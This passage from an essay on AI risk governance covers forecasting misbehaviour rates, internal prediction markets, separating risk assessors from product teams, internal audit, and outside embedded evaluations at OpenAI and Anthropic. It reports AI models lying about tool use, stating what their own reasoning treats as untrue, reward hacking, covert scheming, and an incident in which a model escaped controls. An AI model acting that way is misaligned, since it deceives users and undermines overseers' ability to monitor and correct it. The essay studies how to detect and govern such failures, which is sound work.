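The team might manipulate the count of flaws. It could argue that a flaw isn't serious, delay confirming it until day 31, or pay outsiders less for reporting flaws so that fewer people look. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) studies this problem where employees bet on results they can influence. An employee who had bet on a flaw being found could tip off an outsider. Someone other than the team should therefore define and count the flaws, and the forecast should state how much outside testing it assumes,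 since outsiders won't find flaws in a model they don't test.

Good forecasts of small failures may also be weak evidence about disasters. A team could accurately predict the number of rude or misleading answers and still be wrong about whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Such forecasts are most useful as evidence when the small failure and the disaster have the same cause, for example when both require getting past the same safeguard.

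*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use pre-release tests to forecast harmful behaviour after release. Testers estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so testers can extrapolate to up to 1,000 times as many queries as they ran. A company could test a few thousand queries, record a forecast for a few million, and check that forecast after launch.

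### Forecasts that OpenAI has checked

OpenAI already records some forecasts of how its models will misbehave and publishes how they turned out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The new model writes the next reply in real conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed. An AI grader then measures how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools or producing hateful content. These rates are the forecast, and the same grader measures the rates in real use after release.

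Across several models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one was right. That split could easily be chance. But all five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low:

| Behaviour | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Actual |
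|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Supporting extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating something as true that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 |

Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. These errors could have occurred without anyone wanting a low number, but an executive who relied on these five estimates would still have underestimated the risk.

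The team registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, a day before any of them looked at the results. They used a proper scoring rule to compare these forecasts with a much simpler one, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. After seeing the results, they noticed that they had copied one of the previous rates as 74 instead of 267.7. The error had favoured their method, and correcting it removed the method's apparent lead. Without a registered forecast, outsiders could not have known that the comparison had changed.

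The simulation did better on misbehaviours whose rates changed by at least half, which is where executives most need help. In eight of 11 such cases, its forecasts were closer to the actual rates than the previous model's rates were.

This is a good start, but it covers common misbehaviour, not catastrophic risk. OpenAI warns that the method can't be expected to measure misbehaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of showing up in a simulation of a million. OpenAI also doesn't appear to have tied anyone's pay or compute to the scores.

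OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next model, again included expected rates and warned of "significant biases" in them. It estimated, for example, that 0.056 percent of replies would break the company's harassment policy if no other safeguards caught them.

### Betting markets inside companies

Employees outside a project may know that it is in trouble but have no reason to tell an executive. Some companies have let them bet on the project's outcome in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents then suggests a 30 percent chance.

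*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, though the version published in 2015 doesn't name Koch. At Ford, traders' forecasts of weekly car sales had about a quarter less mean squared error than the company's expert forecasts, although 13 weeks of data are too few to rule out luck. The improvement was similar at Google and 8 to 9 percent at Koch, but those comparisons are less demanding because the experts there were only helping to set up the contracts and may not have tried as hard.

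Traders in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on schedule, where they overpriced success by about 24 percentage points. They showed no clear optimism about demand or product quality and were slightly pessimistic about outside events. People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely to bet on its success. This is some of the most direct evidence that teams inside a technology company are optimistic about their own work, even when other employees can bet against them.

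It doesn't show why. The teams may have wanted to impress executives, since the prices appeared on the company's internal home page. But optimism also rose for a day or so after Google's share price went up, and new employees were especially optimistic, which fits sincere belief better than strategy. By the end of the two and a half years studied, the bias had essentially disappeared, as experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones dropped out.

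Google spent only $10,000 a quarter on the prizes, or between $25 and $100 per active trader, but executives took notice. Traders correctly doubted that Google would fill a senior post it had been trying to fill for six quarters, and an executive joked to staff about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". The company changed its plans and filled the post that quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers instead had a prediction market closed or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. An AI developer could expect similar pressure if, just before a launch, its employees started betting that a safeguard would fail.

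Markets would work better for questions such as whether outsiders will get past a safeguard within a month than for rare disasters. A contract on a 1-in-1,000 disaster would almost never pay out, so employees would have little reason to correct its price. Few people can know about an unreleased model, and a market with few traders is easier to sway. Google also avoided markets on the goals most relevant to its share price, since the prices could have become inside information. Anthropic would have the same problem because its shares now trade publicly.

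### Comparing a model with earlier ones

Scored forecasts can be used to correct later ones, even if nobody is paid for them. Reference-class forecasting does this by applying Kahneman's advice about comparable past cases. The forecaster chooses a group of similar projects, finds out how far their forecasts missed, and adjusts the new forecast by that amount. The British government has used the method since 2004 to correct cost estimates for transport projects.

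OpenAI's published results are enough for a rough version. In 16 of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, the actual rate was no more than 2.25 times the forecast. An executive who wanted a figure that the actual rate would exceed only about one time in five could multiply the next forecast by 2.25. The estimate of 0.056 percent for harassment by GPT-5.5 would become about 0.13 percent. Covering 19 of the 20 forecasts would have required a multiplier of just over 3.5. These multipliers come from one model, and OpenAI has since changed its simulation, so they would need updating after each release.

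The same approach could work for other claims in a risk report. A company could record how long earlier safeguards lasted before someone got past them, how much a model's scores on dangerous tasks rose once outsiders had better tools, and how often a later test overturned a reassuring first result. It should include proposals it rejected, because the optimizer's curse makes forecasts for the approved proposals look worse than the rest. It should choose the comparison group before it sees the new model's results, so a team can't leave out the embarrassing cases.

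The nearest comparisons for catastrophes are accidents in other industries and smaller AI incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. Neither gives a reliable probability, but an executive can still learn from them how often systems have escaped controls that their designers trusted. That record is a reason to ask for stronger evidence when an assessor reports a risk of 1 in 100,000.

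## Separating risk assessors from product teams inside the company

Scoring forecasts against later results can expose an optimistic assessor, but usually only after the model is in use. A company can also try to remove the reasons for optimism beforehand, by making sure the people who want a launch don't manage, pay or supply the people who assess its risk. Banks have tried this for decades, but there is less evidence that it works than its popularity suggests.

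### The three lines model

The usual arrangement is the three lines model, which spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Product teams own the risks they create, a separate risk function supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, suggests who could fill these roles at an AI company. The last column gives weaknesses that critics have found, mostly in banks:

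| Role | Who would fill it | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Own and manage the risk | Research and product managers, up to the chief technology or science officer | The company rewards them for profit |
| Support and challenge | A chief risk officer, with risk, legal and compliance staff | They may lack expertise, grow too close to the product teams, or see only what those teams show them |
| Check both and inform the board | Internal auditors | They may lack the skill, or side with management |

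It isn't obvious where an AI developer's safety staff belong. A team that builds a safeguard is responsible for the risk that the safeguard will fail, so it belongs with the product teams even if it is called a safety team. If the same team also tests the safeguard, no one else has challenged the result. Schuett advises against simply giving the job of challenging such results to existing safety or ethics teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

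In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 percent had adopted the model. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey covering 37 multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But the audits could have made managers feel safer without reducing the risk.

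### Reporting lines and pay

Moving an assessor from a product head's team to a chief risk officer's should reduce strategic exaggeration and motivated reasoning. It won't remove the selection effect, or correct the inside view if the new team shares the product team's assumptions.

Separating risk assessors from product teams achieves little if the heads of both groups report to a chief executive who is impatient to launch. Schuett therefore has the chief risk officer report to the board's risk committee as well. The protection would be stronger if that committee also had to approve the officer's dismissal.

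Even when assessors report to someone outside the product teams, their pay can give them a reason to understate risk. A company can abolish launch bonuses for assessors, but many employees also own shares. An assessor with $2 million of stock loses $20,000 if a delay lowers the share price by 1 percent. The company could pay assessors more in cash and less in stock, or stop them from selling shares for several years so that a later accident would cost them too. Neither helps much if the assessor hopes to be promoted into a product team next year. A compulsory wait before such moves would help, but it would also deter some good candidates. Paying assessors for every danger they find would encourage them to overstate risk.

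### Banks with stronger risk functions

The best-known evidence on the status of risk officers comes from Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), which scored the risk functions of 72 large US bank holding companies every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six parts concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

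They compared the score with each company's tail risk, the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. The mean was 4.7 percent. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher before the financial crisis had about 11 percent lower tail risk during it and fewer bad loans. From 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in a company's own score went with 13 percent lower tail risk the next year. For a company at the mean, that is a fall of about 4.1 percent instead of 4.7 percent, a useful difference but too small to make a reckless bank safe.

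Cautious executives may both take fewer risks and appoint powerful risk officers, so the officers may not be the cause of the lower risk. Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences in culture, but not of a change in executives' caution. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each company's score from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. Stronger risk functions were still linked to lower tail risk. This method is valid only if the peers' changes had no other connection with the company's later risk, and companies of similar size may share regulators and lines of business. Ellul and Yerramilli think executives' caution and risk officers' influence both matter in practice. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), a survey of the literature, points to limited evidence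 that a bank's wider governance determines how strong its risk function is.

The study is only indirect evidence about risk reports, because it measures how much risk the companies ran, not whether anyone described it accurately. A powerful risk officer could have blocked dangerous trades while the reports stayed as optimistic as before. Ellul and Yerramilli also couldn't identify which part of the score mattered. When they compared each company with itself over time, neither the risk officer's relative pay nor the board's oversight predicted tail risk on its own. Appointing an officer wasn't enough, since every company in the sample had one by 2008.

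### Ring-fenced compute and staff

Even with an independent manager and a fixed salary, assessors can't test much if a product team can take their chips. A ring-fenced budget protects against this. In Ozbas's model, fixing part of the budget also reduces what teams can gain by exaggerating.

A fixed percentage of compute suits testing badly, because testers need far more just before a launch than at other times. Suppose a company launches a model every 16 weeks, and testing takes 10 percent of its compute in the four weeks before each launch and 2 percent the rest of the time. A fixed share equal to the average, 4 percent, would be half idle for 12 weeks and then supply only 40 percent of what the testers needed. A fixed share of 10 percent would be enough for every launch, but on average 6 percent of the company's compute would sit idle. With chips this scarce, executives would soon be tempted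 to take the idle compute back.

A better design might give testers first claim on the chips and let other teams use the spare capacity for jobs that can stop at short notice. The arrangement is weakest when testers ask for the chips back, because a product team will say its job can't be interrupted that week. Testers who expect this refusal may run pointless jobs to keep their chips. A log of every request and how long it took to meet would reveal both the delays and the pointless jobs. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to records of compute allocation.

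The company also has to define safety work so that capability teams can't use up the safety budget by relabelling their projects as safety. A definition that covers only dangerous-capability tests, attacks on safeguards and monitoring is easier to enforce but leaves out long-term research such as the Superalignment team's. Separate budgets for these two kinds of work would keep money for one from being spent on the other.

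Another option is to require a set amount of testing instead of reserving a share of compute. For example, the company could forbid a launch until testers have made 1,000 varied attempts at each dangerous task with the best available tools, and give them whatever compute that takes. A minimum like this tends to become the maximum, though, so someone independent of the launch would need to raise it as models change.

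Staff are harder to ring-fence. A company can guarantee a testing team 40 posts, but product teams can still hire away its best virologist.

### NASA's technical authority

NASA has had trouble with safety offices that depend on the programmes they oversee. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle, recounts that the human spaceflight programme paid for NASA's Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance in the early 1960s. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts.

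Columbia broke up on re-entry because insulating foam had punctured its wing at launch. Foam had struck earlier shuttles without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The journalist Graham Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board that investigated the accident: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The board called for an independent technical authority to take over those decisions. According to the recommendation, as carried by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly. The power to decide what counts as an anomaly would also be useful at an AI developer, where someone has to judge whether an alarming test result points to a real danger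 or a bug.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a detailed plan for the authority before shuttles flew again. NASA accepted the criticism and repeated in its own follow-up review that its safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which provided independent testing, analysis and review across the agency, according to NASA (2004). The results were mixed. In comments published by SpaceRef, some reviewers of the return to flight praised the workforce but wrote that leadership failures had made the effort longer and more expensive than necessary.

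In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because of the remaining danger from foam. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them and launched on July 4. The shuttle returned safely, but that doesn't settle who had judged the risk better. Reporting had improved, at least in this case, because the two officials' warning reached the person making the decision, unlike the Thiokol engineers' warning before the Challenger launch. However, the officials' independence didn't give them the final say.

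### The power to delay a launch

Letting assessors stop a launch mainly protects against the company cutting testing or ignoring warnings. It could make their reports either more candid or less. Assessors may write more frankly if their reports will change something. But they also face far more pressure over a report that automatically halts a launch than over one that executives can disregard, and they may start looking for reasons to call a borderline result acceptable.

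One compromise is to let assessors impose a short delay, say two weeks, to finish or repeat a test, and to require the board's agreement for anything longer. Two weeks is short enough that an assessor could impose the delay without risking their career. Executives could still avoid the delay by releasing the model as an "experimental preview", so the rule would have to cover every form of release, including internal use. They could also replace an assessor who imposed delays too often.

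### Getting bad news to the board

Managers can weaken a risk report as they pass it up to the board. If three managers in turn each lower a risk figure by 20 percent, the board receives about half the original. Each can do this without feeling dishonest, because each adjustment is modest. Sending the board the assessor's own version along with the final one would expose the change. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that boards receive outside auditors' full, unredacted reports.

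Separating risk assessors from product teams fails if the directors don't read the assessors' report or can't understand it. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives to tell them what matters, so a chief executive's reassuring two-page summary may influence them more than the 200-page report attached to it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes giving the board its own source of information. The chief risk officer would report how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust that report. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff discuss test results, challenge convenient interpretations, and take complaints from employees who fear their managers.

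Internal audit here means a permanent team that answers to the board. The *Internal Audit Code of Practice* (2025) from the Chartered IIA, Britain's professional body for internal auditors, makes it part of such a team's purpose to assess whether management reports all significant risks to the board. The institute's earlier *Financial Services Code* excludes no part of the organisation from internal audit's scope.

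*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what internal audit would involve at an AI developer. Auditors could examine the model (whether dangerous-capability tests reflect what it can do), the systems around it (whether monitoring would catch misuse) or the governance (whether the right people made decisions with the right information). Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss practical failures. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it left a known security hole open.

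How much auditors can conclude depends on what they are allowed to see:

| Type of information | Examples | What it helps auditors judge |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Who is supposed to decide |
| Procedural | Testing methods, system documentation | Whether the controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, internal messages | Whether staff follow them in practice |
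| Technical | Test results, logs, model weights | Whether the tests and controls work |

Auditors would need operational records to find a sentence that someone deleted from a risk report, and technical logs to find a test that the team ran but never mentioned. With that access, they could also count the rejected candidates and repeated tests so that executives could correct for the selection effect.

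Giving auditors wide access creates a security risk, because more people could steal or leak a model. Gomez and colleagues suggest supervised rooms and time-limited sessions. They say auditors who can't see enough should give only "limited assurance" and explain why. They also favour an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. Auditors who used to work on safety should wait before reviewing controls they helped to design.

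Timing is a bigger problem. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, but AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so three models could pass through a faulty process before an auditor reached it. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks. More frequent audits would also take up the time of the safety staff they are meant to help. Auditors can also team up with the managers they are supposed to monitor, which Schuett notes sometimes happens in other industries.

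### What separation costs

The main objection to separating assessors from product teams is that they will know less about the work and have less influence over it. An assessor who sits with the product team hears about a strange result the same afternoon and can suggest a fix before other work depends on it. A separate assessor may learn of it from a document three weeks later, when a fix would delay the launch and the product team would resent the request.

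Whether separation helps overall, despite assessors noticing fewer flaws, depends on how much pressure an assessor inside the product team is under. Suppose the inside assessor notices 80 percent of serious flaws but reports only three-quarters of those, so executives learn of 60 percent. A separate assessor who notices half and reports them all would tell executives about fewer flaws. But if pressure leads the inside assessor to report only half of what they notice, executives learn of 40 percent, and the separate assessor does better. Using both would reveal 80 percent of flaws in the first case and 70 percent in the second, provided that the flaws one assessor fails to report are unrelated to those the other fails to report.

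This favours a mixed arrangement, in which testers work beside the product team every day but a separate group sets their pay, keeps the full list of tests and repeats some of them. The group needn't repeat many. If a team has run 40 tests and reported three results too favourably, rerunning eight tests chosen at random gives about a 50 percent chance of including at least one of those three. The group must draw its sample from automatic logs, since a team that wants to hide a test would leave it off any list it wrote itself.

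Assessors can be separate from a product team and still understand its work. Feynman praised the testing of the space shuttle's flight software, which was done by a separate group of experts in that software. But a risk officer hired from a bank would find it much harder to challenge a virologist's reading of a laboratory study.

### The EU Code and what developers have adopted

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to making the three lines model an official expectation. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility for assessing and reducing risk. Commitment 8 names four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and assuring the board or another independent body that the process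 is adequate. A developer can satisfy this part of the Code by, among other things, giving the monitoring role to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development.

The Code also requires management to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and compute, in proportion to the risk. This is much weaker than a ring-fenced budget, because it sets no amount and doesn't stop executives from moving chips later. As signs of a good risk culture, the Code lists incentives and independence that encourage unbiased risk assessment, and anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey at OpenAI could show whether staff are afraid to speak up, which outsiders can't determine.

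Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement powers start on August 2, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code lets companies decide how to organise and staff the assurance role. A signatory could also fulfil much of it only on paper. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a free template for complying with the Code, has sections on risk responsibilities and on adequate resources for testing. The template is useful to a company that intends to follow it, but another company could adopt the same text without acting on it.

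Adoption seems to have been slow. Judging from public information in 2024, Schuett found that frontier developers mostly lacked a chief risk officer and an internal audit function. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole, rather than particular models and security controls. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet have internal auditors, but Schuett wrote in 2022 that such teams often neglected AI's risks to society.

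Anthropic took a partial step when it had a separate internal team review its pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and published the review. OpenAI's proposed dissent reports would be another partial step, giving its senior leaders a second opinion on each training run. Neither company appears to have published who sets its assessors' pay or how much testing compute is reserved for them, so outsiders can't tell whether these reviewers are more independent than the people they review.

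## Assessment by outsiders

A reviewer inside an AI developer depends on the company for a salary, a career and chips. An outside assessor has fewer of these ties, but may still want to please a company that chooses and pays them. Economists have measured this effect among pollution auditors in India, where it was possible to repeat the auditors' measurements.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, takes pollution readings, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The formal rules are strict. A firm can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can decertify auditors whose reports are inaccurate. Yet auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it costs to take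 the readings, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and chose half at random for these changes:

- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
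- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, enough to cover the readings and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the agency found them to be.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of audits. Some auditors worked at factories under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The problem was therefore mainly the arrangement, since replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't fully explain the improvement.

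The factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, because a regulator could act on the better reports. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, although they found some separate evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Rechecks may deter less in AI because there are fewer assessments. An auditor who invents readings at ten factories, each with a one-in-five chance of a recheck, has an 89 percent chance of facing at least one. At the same rate, an assessor who slants two reports on AI models would have a 36 percent chance. To get the same deterrence, someone would have to recheck individual tests within each report.

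### Credit ratings that borrowers pay for

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Usually the borrower, called the issuer, pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

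Some outsiders cite a study by Griffin and Tang of two teams inside one credit rating agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The surveillance team judged the debt more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. Later downgrades were more likely where the two teams disagreed more.

Both teams worked for the same agency and faced the same competitors, so comparing their estimates is close to the test that would separate internal incentives from race pressure at an AI developer. The surveillance team may also have had better information or methods, so the business tie isn't the only possible explanation. Still, one company rarely produces two estimates that can be checked against a later outcome.

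Reforms have mostly kept the basic arrangement. In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront, which should make it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee over a bad rating. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change financial auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

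### METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators of frontier models have mostly tested them through a remote connection before release. This can show what a model does, but it reveals little about how the developer monitors the model or decides what to report. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for embedded assessments, in which evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work. The evaluators usually work in the company's offices, as government inspectors do in banks and nuclear plants.

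METR carried out the first of these assessments in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. That is a lot for one person to find in that time, and it suggests that Anthropic's staff had overestimated the system. But their earlier reports count as optimistic only if they had evidence of the weaknesses or hadn't looked as hard as they claimed.

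METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the second assessment in July and August, when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had behaved. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was far too much material for a small team to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An outside assessment can lack staff and access just as an internal one can, and its failure to find something is then equally weak evidence of safety.

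Both assessments needed the developer's agreement, but outsiders can still publish unwelcome findings. A November METR report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, whatever other companies did. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

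### The terms of OpenAI's programme

Later that month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that assessors would check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up and whether staff followed the case's conditions. Developers would get time to fix problems before the assessors published them, and could ask for redactions. This delay makes sense when publication could help an attacker. But the published report should record that the developer's own assessment had missed the problem, or readers won't learn how reliable that assessment was.

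OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Their assignments are quite different:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures its own tests may have missed |
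| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means) |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. METR can set its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment.

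Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions under which outsiders work. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. They can also read selected internal tests, safety-case documents and many records of earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

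**Conflicts of interest.** Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI supplies its computing, equipment and office space, so the assessors' tests use the same chips that OpenAI's teams compete for. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has published the programme's protocols, which include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

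An unpaid assessor may still want something from the company. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, and Transluce could worry that a harsh first report would lose it that work. Goodfire had more money at stake. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a possible sale on that scale would matter far more to an assessor than an assessment fee.

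Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's safety committee. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which is valuable because the warnings employees gave executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face incident reportedly had no effect.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The committee will get the complete findings, but Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face incident mainly involved an unreleased research model, so if Transluce found a similar danger, the directors would learn of it but the public might not.

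Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

### Critics' objections and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff message each other. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

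That last rule would make an optimistic risk report harder to uncover. Someone who saw a colleague delete a bad result from a draft may be willing to tell an outsider privately, but not if the company finds out first. Employees may already be wary after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly.

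OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

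Developers also have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators working in a developer's office may see trade secrets unrelated to their work, and that supporting evaluators takes employees' time. They suggest supervising evaluators, restricting what they can take away, and keeping them apart from unrelated projects. These measures would protect secrets without stopping employees from speaking to an evaluator in confidence.

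Some of the assessors share the critics' view. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale think their organization may be unable to reach a definitive result.

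Apollo's willingness to say this while its staff are working at OpenAI is some evidence of independence. But it has still agreed to take part, and a company can mention an outside assessment in its publicity even if the assessor considers the terms inadequate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the programme began, warned that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The worry about access has come true to some extent. The worry about the weight of findings can't be judged until a finding threatens a launch.

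### Comparison with GovAI's recommendations

Charnock and several colleagues work at GovAI, and their recommendations are stricter than OpenAI's terms on most points. The right-hand column uses the terms that Transluce and Apollo have described:

| | Charnock and colleagues | OpenAI's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Equal to employees doing similar work | Selected models, tests and records |
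| Requests for more | Developer agrees unless it has a specific reason, which it shares | OpenAI decides; Transluce publishes refusals |
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Public reports | Detailed, at least quarterly | One from Transluce, two from Apollo |
| Editorial control | Evaluator keeps it; developer can redact only sensitive information | Evaluator keeps it, but Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
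| Serious concerns | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body | Executives and the board's safety committee |
| Developer's response | A published plan, with progress reports | Not included in Transluce's terms |

The programme comes closest to the recommendations on escalation and furthest from them on access. Access matters more at first for finding optimistic reports, because assessors must find a problem before they can escalate it.

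Transluce will see several of the relevant documents. It could compare a safety case with the test records behind it and notice if the written claim is too strong. But OpenAI selects which tests Transluce reviews. Transluce can report that OpenAI refused to show it a test, but, like the buyer in Milgrom's model, it first has to know that a test is missing. A complete list of tests, even without the results, would therefore help a lot and reveal relatively few secrets.

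Charnock and colleagues also want particularly serious concerns to reach a government body if the company's own oversight fails. Under Transluce's terms, concerns go no further than the board. That may be enough if an executive has ignored a warning, but not if the directors also want the launch.

### What outsiders found in Google DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how reviewers can find weaknesses in a developer's reasoning even without inside access. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months.

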